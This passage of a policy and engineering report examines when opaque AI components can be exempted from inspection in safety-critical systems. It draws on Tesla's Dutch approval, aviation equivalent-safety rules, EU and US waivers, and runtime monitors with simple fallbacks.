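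| Feature | Hurricane forecasting | Reactor protection |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Staff can score each forecast within days | Real demands are rare, so years may pass without one |
| Chance to correct an error | A new forecast follows in six hours | The system may have only seconds to act |
| Other methods in parallel | Several physics-based models | Conventional equipment can run in parallel, but the safety case would then depend on it |
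| Who decides | A forecaster | Usually the equipment, because a person would be too slow |
| Room for measurable improvement | Large, because existing errors are large | Small, because the best existing systems rarely fail |

The claim that a black-box component is safer holds up if the comparison measures the relevant harm under real conditions of use, and if errors are found before they do serious damage. A reactor operator could make such a comparison with great effort, but would struggle to find errors in time.

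### The cost of refusing

An assessor who refuses a better system also affects people's safety. According to Google DeepMind, tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people over the past 50 years and caused $1.4 trillion in losses. The company found that its model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives people an extra day to prepare.

When Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the National Hurricane Center had predicted its track four days ahead to within 11 nautical miles. Slides from NOAA, the center's parent agency, rank DeepMind's model as the best individual model for that storm. In Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center*, the head of Jamaica's weather service says that early evacuation saves lives. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that a year later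 the model correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle for Hurricane Isaias, while conventional models first favoured Louisiana.

How many lives the model saved is unclear from these cases, because the forecasters had other guidance and might have issued similar warnings without it. But the cases do show that refusing an exception also needs a justification. The harm done by refusing is the harm people suffer under the existing method minus the harm they would suffer with the AI. That difference may be close to zero for a reactor whose conventional shutdown system works well.

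There is also usually an option between giving the AI full authority and not using it. The NHC treated DeepMind's model as experimental guidance in 2025, and in 2026 added it to some of the combined forecasts that its staff consult. If an advisory role already provides most of the benefit, refusing to let the AI act alone gives up only the rest.

### Safety does not depend on the component

If the rest of the system stays safe whatever the AI does, the assessor needs much less evidence about the AI. This is Bloomfield and Rushby's dependability perspective. They note that engineers used very similar methods years ago for commercial software of uncertain origin.

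An AI component can still increase the risk by making the safety equipment act more often. Suppose that a conventional shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands. Under ordinary control the plant needs it once a year, so the dangerous event happens once in 1,000 years. If an AI controller causes ten demands a year, the result is

10 per year × 0.001 = 0.01 per year, or once in 100 years.

The risk has grown tenfold even though the operator claimed no safety benefit from the AI. The case therefore needs a limit on how often the AI triggers the plant's protection. This limit is usually modest enough for a trial to support.

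People can also come to depend on a component that the safety case treats as optional. A control room might install a language model to summarise alarms and label it advisory. If the operators stop reading the full list, an alarm missing from the summary becomes a safety problem. Bloomfield and Rushby cite studies of two AI systems, one for monitoring prescription drugs and one for facial recognition in criminal justice. In both studies, analysts who also examined the surrounding organisation found previously unrecognised hazards.

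The strongest of the five reasons is that safety does not depend on the AI, when the operator can prove it. Conventional equipment must be able to stop every dangerous output, the AI must not overload that equipment, and staff must be able to work safely without the AI. The operator can check the last point by switching the AI off during exercises. If only another neural network can recognise a dangerous output, safety still depends on AI.

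### An emergency makes delay worse

In an emergency, waiting for an assessment can do more harm than a flawed component would. The operator has to show this, which requires estimating how often the component will fail. Earlier tests may be poor evidence for that estimate, because emergencies tend to bring unusual conditions.

During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air quality figures from BreezoMeter, which used a secret machine learning model. Rudin recounts that the model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models showed it was dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have given a reliable answer. The emergency did not justify choosing the black box, because a tested alternative already existed.

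The forecasters who used AI during Hurricane Melissa were in a better position because they had examined the model beforehand and could compare it with others as the storm developed.

Where no such preparation exists, a quick test can still help. Thirty representative demands without failure support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of one in ten. That would be a great improvement over no protection, but it would be a poor reason to replace a working safety system.

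An emergency exception is sound if a cautious estimate favours using the component, no inspected alternative is ready, and the permission ends on a fixed date. Some laws let officials waive requirements in an emergency, but a waiver provides no evidence that the component is safe. The operator should continue the inspection while the component is in use, because the emergency justifies only a delay in completing it.

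### The supplier will not disclose, or inspection costs too much

A supplier's refusal to provide evidence explains why it is missing but does not make the component any safer. Rudin describes a conflict of interest in which the company selling a secret model earns money from each prediction, while a prisoner kept in jail by a scoring error bears the harm. The company has less reason to make the model simple and easy to check because secrecy protects its profits.

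Suppliers can reasonably reply that they may not invest in a product if competitors can copy it, and Rudin acknowledges that BreezoMeter might never have built its model under a transparency rule. But a confidentiality agreement can protect trade secrets and still allow inspection. Rudin also suggests paying a developer a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public.

Some people argue that publishing a model would let others manipulate it. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that someone who tries to raise a credit score ends up managing money better. That argument would not reassure a security agency whose opponents want to avoid detection. Confidential inspection addresses that case too, because the assessor can see the model while the agency's opponents cannot.

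Cost is a more understandable reason for an exception. Building an interpretable model takes computing time, expert knowledge and staff that many organisations lack. Rudin considers a flawed model more expensive than this effort when the stakes are high. When the possible harm is small, an operator can reasonably spend less on inspection, just as nuclear regulators require less for lower safety classes.

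In a high-assurance setting, neither a supplier's refusal nor cost alone justifies an exception. Cost can be a reason to look for a substitute, and a substitute that gives comparable protection does justify an exception.

### When someone has a right to reasons

Good performance and careful monitoring may not be enough to justify an exception when a decision affects a particular person's rights. If a black box recommends keeping a prisoner in jail, monitoring can show that such recommendations are usually right, but the prisoner needs to know whether this one is right, and why, to challenge it.

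The complexity of COMPAS shows what can go wrong. People enter the answers to its questions by hand. If they make a mistake in 1% of 130 entries, the chance that a form contains at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73.

Nearly three in four forms would contain an error, and a prisoner who cannot see how the score works has little chance of finding out whether the error changed the score. The score also leaves out how serious the current crime was. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this and so cannot tell how far to adjust the score.

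An explanation produced afterwards may not help. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simpler model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin argues that this did not follow, because age and criminal history are linked to race in the data and COMPAS might have used only those. A prisoner who received such an explanation could use an appeal to dispute a reason that played no part in the decision.

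London would object that human decisions are often opaque too, and that people make up reasons afterwards. This is a fair criticism of judges, but it justifies requiring better reasons from them, not accepting a machine that gives none. When Rudin wrote, European data protection law already restricted fully automated decisions with legal effects, though she thought it unclear whether the law required explanations to be complete or even accurate.

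Officials who order an evacuation because of a hurricane forecast can explain the decision to residents by describing the likely path, the uncertainty and the danger of staying, even if nobody can explain the model's weights. A parole board that relies on a secret score cannot give a comparable explanation, because the score is itself part of the reason for its decision. If a person has a right to that explanation, the board needs a model whose actual calculation it can show.

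## Which legal routes allow an exception, and how have they been used?

An operator with a sound reason for an exception also needs someone with the legal power to grant it. Some routes require the applicant to show that the product is at least as safe as one that meets the normal rules. Others let an official waive a requirement if meeting it would take too long or obstruct important work.

| Route | Who decides | Main test | Duration |
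|---|---|---|---|
| EU vehicle approval, Article 39 | A national approval authority, then the European Commission after member states vote | At least equivalent safety and environmental protection | Provisional in one country, then at least 36 months if the Commission agrees |
| Aircraft special condition | The aviation authority | An extra rule gives safety equivalent to the existing rules | As long as the design's certificate |
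| Aircraft equivalent-safety finding | The aviation authority | Other features make up for the unmet rule | As long as the design's certificate |
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | A national market surveillance authority | Exceptional reasons, such as protecting life or public security | A limited period while the normal assessment continues |
| US federal waiver, memorandum M-25-21 | The agency's own chief AI officer | Compliance would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | No end date, but the officer must certify it again every year |

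### Tesla and the European exemption for new vehicle technology

Before a manufacturer can sell a type of car in the European Union, a national authority must approve the design. Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858 allows exceptions for new technology that is incompatible with existing rules. According to *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), a presentation from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the manufacturer must explain why its technology cannot meet a rule, describe the measures that make it at least as safe as the rule would, and prove this with test results.

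They also explain why some AI needs this route. Conventional driver assistance has separate stages for sensing, planning and acting, while an end-to-end system uses one large model to turn sensor data into driving commands. Engineers cannot always keep such a model within the specific limits in UN Regulation 171, the rule for driver assistance, and its behaviour may not be repeatable enough for traditional tests.

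Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a system of this type. It takes over many driving tasks, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. RDW had approved it by mid-April 2026, citing Article 39 as the legal basis, according to heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*. Ford had already used Article 39 for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, according to RDW.

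RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that, over 18 months, the authority carried out more than 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. The authority also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. The main comparison was with recent Teslas that lacked the system and complied with European rules.

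This comparison fits the legal test, but the test sets a modest standard. The exemption is from rules for driver assistance, so Tesla had to match the safety of other cars with driver assistance, not approach the failure rates expected of aircraft. RDW also attributes much of the system's safety to strict driver monitoring, and in its first statement it called the system safer than other driver assistance for this reason. By June it claimed only that the system was at least as safe, which is all that Article 39 requires.

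The attentive driver is therefore an important compensating control. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman has asked the American road safety regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The videos of sleeping drivers are weak evidence about Dutch cars, because RDW says the European and American versions of the software are not comparable. But they show why an authority should test the monitoring as carefully as the driving.

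By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without what RDW calls a relevant incident. By the 3/n rule, this supports a rate of no more than one such incident per eight million kilometres. This provides almost no evidence about deaths, because ordinary cars would have fewer than 0.2 fatal accidents over the same distance at the average American rate. The distance driven before approval was one-thirteenth as long.

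Outsiders cannot check much of the remaining evidence. Popa reports that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed, and RDW says it cannot always release commercially sensitive information. In its letter *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objects that the system seems to go beyond even the planned amendments to Regulation 171.

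The approval's conditions continue to apply after the cars are on the road. Tesla must report to RDW every month instead of every year, and Gouweleeuw and Mostert say that software updates must be assessed for their effect on the exemptions. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that RDW approved changes in November to reduce how far the system may exceed a speed limit. On a road with a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, the maximum would fall from 75 to 55.

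The Dutch approval is provisional, but other countries may accept it on their own territory. Approval across the EU requires a vote by the member states. Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, counted 12 of the 27 in favour by late November, three fewer than Tesla needed. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says the vote could be held on 15 December and notes that the product is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. If the Commission refuses authorisation, the provisional approval ends six months later. If it grants authorisation, it should also start adapting the general rules so that later manufacturers no longer need an exception.

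### Equivalent safety in aircraft certification

In US aviation, the FAA writes a special condition when a design has a novel or unusual feature that the existing rules do not adequately cover. This is an extra rule for that design, and it must establish a level of safety equivalent to the existing rules. If a design fails to meet a rule that does cover it, the FAA can find that other features compensate and provide equivalent safety. EASA, the FAA's European counterpart, has similar powers.

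A manufacturer may also petition the FAA for an exemption. It must explain why the exemption would benefit the public, and either why it would not harm safety or how it would provide at least as much safety as the rule. Cost alone is not a sufficient reason for an exemption.

These tests can still fail if the evidence is wrong. In 2007 the FAA wrote special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787. Boeing's analysis predicted that a battery would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013 two batteries failed within ten days, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, and the FAA grounded the American 787s.

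Engineers could take those batteries apart and study how they failed, but an applicant with an opaque neural network would find it harder to prove equivalent safety. For a function whose failure could be catastrophic, the network would have to be as safe as inspected software, and testing alone cannot show that. A special condition is legally possible for such a network, but most of the evidence would have to come from the equipment around it.

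### EASA's proposed rules and the pilots' objection

EASA is also drafting general rules for AI. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. Neither proposal is yet a binding rule under which an applicant could certify a network.

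The proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, extends its guidance to more kinds of AI and more automated systems. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, describes four levels of AI:

- Level 0 systems gather or analyse information without interacting directly with a user or influencing a decision.
- Level 1 systems help people to obtain information, analyse it or make decisions.
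- Level 2 systems work with people and can decide or act automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention at the time.

The levels describe how much authority a system has, and a Level 1 adviser can be as opaque as a Level 3 controller. EASA bases the assurance it expects on both the level and the harm a failure could cause. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the 2025 proposal, EASA says it will initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be and will forbid safety-related systems from learning while in operation. Developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled process.

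EASA's guidance for Level 1 and 2 applications accepts that developers may be unable to explain a model sufficiently, and this does not automatically rule out approval. The applicant must decide whether too much risk remains after applying learning assurance, EASA's process for controlling how a model is developed, and considering the available explanations. If so, the applicant must add a separate layer of protection, such as a monitor with a conventional backup. The 2025 proposal also includes safety risk mitigation among its main elements. EASA insists that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", so the extra layer must compensate for the gaps in explanation.

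The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, is much less willing to accept this exchange. It told Halldale that black boxes are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation. It thinks calling a system AI does not justify a lower level of understanding. It also opposes rules that could give AI even limited operational authority, which conflicts with EASA's plans for Level 2.

Both organisations want AI to be as safe as other aircraft equipment, but they disagree about whether other safeguards can replace an understanding of how it works. ECA warns that a system outside its operating domain may produce a made-up answer without alerting the crew. ECA has the stronger case if nothing simpler can detect the wrong answer, because a pilot who receives a plausible but false answer has no reason to intervene.

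### Why American medical device rules accept opaque models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, many of which analyse images with neural networks. Their developers did not need an exception for opacity, because the FDA does not require a complete explanation of a model's calculations. It relies largely on evidence of performance, and it encourages developers to tell users how a device works and where it may fail.

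Developers bring most of these devices to market by showing that the new device has the same intended use as an existing one and is at least as safe and effective. For a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, the FDA can instead weigh the benefits against the risks directly.

The FDA took this second approach in 2018 with IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. In a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. It therefore missed about one in eight of the patients it was meant to detect, a failure rate too high for a protection system to meet even SIL 1.

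The device can still improve care because many people with diabetes do not have a yearly eye examination, and the disease usually develops slowly enough for a later test to find it. Its errors are also common enough to measure in a trial of a few hundred people. Reactor protection differs from eye screening in much the same ways as it differs from hurricane forecasting, so the FDA's record offers little support for using an opaque model in reactor protection.

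Since late 2022, American law has also explicitly allowed predetermined change control plans, which let the FDA agree in advance to changes a developer plans to make to a model after approval. In the plan, the developer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what benefits and risks they may bring. For example, if the FDA agrees to a plan to retrain a model for a new type of camera, and the retrained model passes the agreed tests, the developer can release it without another application. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

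The plan controls when a new version may enter service, but a test of average accuracy could still miss that the retrained model has become worse for a group of patients. Comparisons with existing devices can also allow the accepted level of performance to fall gradually. If each of five successive devices detected one percentage point less disease than the one before, every comparison could look close even though detection had fallen by five points in total.

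### The temporary derogation in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before selling it or putting it into service. Article 46 lets a national market surveillance authority authorise a particular system before the assessment is complete, but only for exceptional reasons concerning public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets.

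In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities may start using a system before they have permission, but they must apply for it during use or soon after. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard the results.

Article 46 postpones the formal procedure, but the authority may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. An operator therefore could not use this route to deploy a system that it knew was too inaccurate. The authority must also inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object.

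Few high-assurance systems could use Article 46. Aircraft, cars and railways mainly follow their own laws, and products such as medical devices use the derogations in the laws that already govern them. The article could apply to AI that helps control road traffic or an electricity network. Providers normally assess the conformity of these systems themselves, so using Article 46 would postpone a self-assessment rather than an outside inspection.

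Nobody needs the Article 46 derogation yet, so there is no record of use from which to judge how strictly authorities will apply it. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products.

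### Waivers inside the US government

US federal agencies can waive some of the rules for their own AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), also known as memorandum M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which normally includes AI whose output is a principal basis for controlling traffic, moving vehicles or running safety-critical infrastructure. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

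The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment with an independent reviewer, monitoring, staff training and human oversight. They do not require anyone to inspect the model. An agency without access to the code, model or data can test the service by observing its answers, or send test data to the supplier and get the results back. An agency can therefore use a black box without a waiver. Granting a waiver may remove a measure that compensates for the lack of inspection.

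The agency's chief AI officer decides whether to grant an exception and cannot delegate that decision. The officer must write a risk assessment for the particular system and conclude that compliance would either increase overall risks to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, considers this standard more permissive than the Biden administration's, but the 2024 memorandum that set the earlier standard used almost the same words.

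The officer must reconsider a waiver if conditions change significantly. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office (OMB), required agencies to report each waiver within 30 days and publish summaries by 3 April 2026. If an agency keeps a use secret, it must still publish the number of requirements waived.

Published waivers are rare. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies using one. The department waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. It did not classify the tool as high-impact, so it may not have needed the waiver.

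Agencies can avoid the minimum practices without a waiver, so the small number of waivers does not show that they nearly always follow the practices. A small, temporary pilot is exempt, although the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. An agency can also decide that a system is not high-impact, as the Department of Energy did when it reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

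FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes a more troubling case, involving a tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had used to read number plates since September 2025. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed the tool as a pilot again without giving a reason, and removed the entries about its safeguards, which had said only "in-progress". A count of waivers would not include this change.

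DHS has since given its chief AI officer wider powers. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the officer may now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on particular uses. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that the directive requires no independent review, notice to Congress or expiry date for waivers.

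The same memorandum allows a stricter form of waiver. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, offers model wording that calls for an agency to list the compensating controls that remain, such as human review and audit logs, and to state how long the waiver will last. The wording does not call for the agency to show that these controls give as much protection as the missing practice.

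### What the choice of test does to risk

Suppose agencies propose 100 AI systems, ten of which have a dangerous fault. Independent review normally catches six of the ten, so four enter service. If the agencies replace the review with audits that catch only three, seven faulty systems remain in use.

A test of equivalent safety would rule out this substitution because it leaves seven faulty systems instead of four. Under M-25-21, a chief AI officer could still allow it if they concluded that independent review would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must assess the risk, but the memorandum sets no limit on how much extra risk is acceptable. The decision may be right if delay would do even more harm, but the people exposed to the seven faulty systems still bear a risk that the normal rule would have reduced.

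The memorandum's other ground for a waiver is closer to an equivalence test, because the officer must find that following the rule would increase overall risk. For example, an agency might show that requiring a person to approve an emergency shutdown would delay it dangerously. If the officer is right, such a waiver should make people safer.

Equivalent safety has a different weakness, because it depends on what the system is compared with. A driver assistance system that is as safe as others of its kind may still be far too unreliable to drive without a person watching. If Tesla later wanted to remove the driver, evidence that its cars were as safe as other supervised cars would not be enough, because that equivalence depended partly on the driver's attention.

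## Can a runtime monitor and a fallback stand in for inspection?

The Dutch authority approved Tesla's driving system partly because a driver watches the road and can take over. A runtime monitor automates that job. It is a separate mechanism that watches a component in operation and can block or override it. The system then switches to the fallback, which is a simpler behaviour or a safe state.

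Inspection would show an assessor how a component behaves in untested situations. A monitor does not provide that knowledge, but it checks each situation as it arises. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides from an aircraft equipment maker, describes using monitors to keep a learned component's possible unexpected behaviour from affecting safety. A monitor can therefore keep the whole system safe, but only from dangers it can recognise, and it does not show that the component does its job well.

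### How the Simplex architecture works

Many of these designs follow the Simplex architecture. Sha (2001) proposed "using simplicity to control complexity" and questioned the common belief that building software in several different ways makes it robust. A Simplex system has an unverified complex controller, a verified simple controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Zheng and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models.

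The system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as holding the present speed.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would leave the vehicle.
3. It checks that the predicted state is safe and that the simple controller could still keep the vehicle safe from there.
4. If both are true, the vehicle carries out the action.
5. If either is false, the simple controller takes over, for example by braking.

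The monitor must check that the simple controller can still keep the vehicle safe, because a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour one metre from a wall has not crashed but cannot stop in time. Engineers define a set of recoverable states from which the fallback can always keep the vehicle inside the set. If the vehicle starts in the set and the monitor allows only actions that keep it there, it never leaves, whatever the AI proposes. This argument requires no knowledge of the AI component's internals.

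The timing depends on how far the vehicle travels before it stops. Take a driverless shuttle moving at 15 metres per second, or 54 kilometres an hour, that can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Suppose the monitor needs 0.5 seconds to detect an obstacle, and that switching control and applying the brakes takes another 0.3 seconds. With speed v, total delay t and braking rate a, the distance is

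vt + v²/2a = 15 × 0.8 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 12 + 22.5 = 34.5 metres.

The monitor must therefore be able to detect a stationary obstacle at least 34.5 metres away. After detecting one, it can leave the AI in control until 28.5 metres remain. Switching and braking take 27 metres, and the other 1.5 metres allow for the distance covered between checks at ten checks a second. If a wet road halves the braking rate, the required detection distance rises to 57 metres.

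The monitor's range thus limits the vehicle's speed. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a conventional obstacle detector based on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Earlier work proved that this detector finds any obstacle of height y at distance x as long as

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the detection method. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres. The detector is then certain to find an object 0.7 metres high within 30 metres, which allows the shuttle to travel at about 50 kilometres an hour. A person lying on the ground might be only 0.3 metres high. The guarantee then begins at 10 metres, and the safe speed falls to about 24 kilometres an hour. An AI that recognises people 200 metres away does not raise either limit, because the safety argument takes no credit for it.

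### The mathematics of a monitor that may be perfect

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so it had to meet a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of one in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) point out that an assessor might reasonably believe the simpler system to be perfect, meaning that it would never fail however long it ran.

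Their reasoning also applies to an AI component with a monitor. Call a situation in which a wrong output would be dangerous a demand. Let p be the chance that the component fails on a random demand, and q the chance that the monitor contains any fault that could make it miss a failure. If the component works, the monitor isn't needed. If the monitor is perfect, it catches every failure. Harm therefore requires a failed component and an imperfect monitor. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect monitor misses every failure, which gives

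probability of joint failure ≤ p × q = 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

Assessors can multiply the probability that the component fails on a demand by the probability that the monitor's design contains a fault, because whether the design contains a fault does not change from one demand to the next. If the component fails on a foggy morning, that shows the conditions were difficult, but it does not make a fault in the monitor's design more likely.

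Two ordinary channels are different because each has some chance of failing on any given demand. Fog can make a person hard to recognise for two camera networks at once, so when one fails, the other is more likely to fail too. The chance that both fail is the product of their pfds plus the covariance, which measures how far the same demands are difficult for both. The covariance is usually positive, and assessors seldom know its size. They therefore cannot assume that two networks that each fail once in 1,000 demands will fail together only once in a million.

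The formula greatly reduces the testing needed. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 representative demands without failure support a pfd of one in 1,000 for the component. Supporting one in 100,000 by testing alone would take about 300,000 demands. The remaining factor of 100 comes from confidence in the monitor.

That confidence has to come from inspection. Littlewood and Rushby would expect a formal specification, a proof that the monitor satisfies it, and tests without failure. They consider values of q between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for thoroughly analysed software. A single failure in the final tests disproves the claim that the monitor is perfect, and the developers must then replace it. The assessor therefore still has to inspect a component, but it is a small conventional program, which is feasible to inspect, instead of a large neural network.

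A neural network that recognises people could not serve as the monitor in this calculation. Its developers expect it to make some mistakes, so the chance that it is imperfect is practically one. The bound becomes 1/1,000 × 1, so adding the monitor does not lower it.

In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out that p and q are uncertain in practice, and that an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If the component fails a test, for example, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the monitor's requirements too. To allow for such common causes, Littlewood and Rushby add one in 100,000 to the bound in their example, which doubles it.

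Littlewood and Povyakalo developed another method, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that p is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that q is too. The doubts of 5% and 10% add to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% confident that the joint failure rate is below one in 100 million. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) covers an assessor's linked beliefs in more detail.

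### Needless interventions

A monitor can also stop a system that is in no danger. Real dangers are rare, but any check can raise a false alarm. Suppose a monitor checks a train ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. At 36,000 checks an hour, it stops the train needlessly about every 28 hours. If the train runs continuously and meets one real danger a year, there will be more than 300 needless stops for every necessary one.

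Each needless stop disrupts operation and may create a new danger, such as a rear-end collision. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add the expected harm from false alarms to the expected harm from missed dangers. A monitor improves safety only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Engineers can try to prove that it never acts needlessly, but this is separate from proving that it never misses a danger.

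Attempts to reduce false alarms can also disable a monitor when it is needed. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the pumps, and both had known faults. The aircraft's logic selected one as healthier, but that computer could not transmit its commands, which were correct. A separate device measured the fuel and could raise an alarm, but the warning computer ignored that alarm unless both pump computers had failed.

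Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the pump computers had better information. The crew landed in Amsterdam, and investigators recommended that the separate device should always be able to trigger the warning. Likewise, an AI component's report that it is healthy should never switch off its monitor. Littlewood and Rushby also conclude that a monitor should check what matters for the safety of the whole system. In this case, that meant checking whether fuel reached the engines. Checking each computer against its own specification might have found nothing wrong.

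Adding a layer that intervenes earlier and more gently can also reduce disruption. Bloomfield and Rushby describe nuclear plants in which a limitation system brings the reactor back within its normal range, so that the shutdown system rarely has to act. In a car, the main AI might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A basic emergency system would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A safety system between the two could change lanes earlier. The main safety claim still rests on the emergency system, but the middle layer makes emergency interventions rare enough for passengers to accept.

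### Monitors in flight

The US Air Force has used an automatic ground collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters since 2014. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. It has saved more than ten pilots, including some who had lost consciousness. It was built to protect against human mistakes, but the same check would work if a neural network were flying.

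NASA has tested a broader set of functions. Ancel (2024) describes a flight campaign in which onboard software monitored the autopilot, estimated risks such as loss of control, and responded to hazards. In one set of tests, the software commanded the aircraft's avoidance manoeuvres. These flights show that the mechanism can work on a real aircraft, but a test campaign is far too short to establish a very low failure rate.

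Engineers still have to decide what the monitor should enforce. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, Dunlap, Rowanhill and colleagues (2022) studied a neural network that flies an aircraft in formation while a monitor prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside permitted airspace. They used a hazard analysis of the whole system to identify the limits the monitor needed to enforce.

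Formal verification can also show where a monitor is needed. Cofer (2023) reports an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network always turned away when two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, but not when another aircraft approached and was already at the minimum distance. A monitor that measures the distance could take over in that case, so the engineers could protect against the network's mistake without first having to explain it.

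All these monitors deal with hazards that engineers can describe using positions, heights and speeds. Conventional instruments can measure an aircraft's position and height, and the ground does not move, but a monitor for a car has to detect where people are.

### When the monitor needs AI to perceive danger

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish monitors that engineers can assure conventionally from those that depend on AI. The difference usually lies in where the monitor gets its information about its surroundings.

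| Source of the monitor's information | If the main AI misses a pedestrian | Strength of the assurance |
|---|---|---|
| The same AI perception | The monitor misses the pedestrian too | None against errors of perception |
| Separate AI perception | The monitor may detect the pedestrian | Weak, because both may fail in the same difficult scene |
| Conventional sensing | The monitor brakes if the pedestrian is within its proven range | Strong within that range, but with abrupt stops |
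| Separate AI perception backed by conventional sensing | The AI monitor may react early, and the conventional one can still brake | Strong within the proven range, with fewer abrupt stops |

Several published safety rules for self-driving cars have the weakness in the first row. Bloomfield and Rushby mention Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which checks planned actions against safe-driving rules but relies on the main system's perception of the road.

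Conventional sensing avoids this weakness but covers fewer dangers. One American study sorted accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, and a forward-facing emergency brake addresses only some of them. The American Automobile Association tested current emergency braking systems, some of which use AI themselves, and found them somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against side-on collisions at junctions.

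Different sensors help because they have different weaknesses. Darkness, for example, affects a camera more than a lidar. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that groups of perception systems are generally more reliable than their individual members, but they know of no good way to show how much a particular combination improves reliability. Combining the results can also introduce errors. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona had cameras, radar and lidar, and its label for her kept changing, partly because the software switched which sensor it gave priority.

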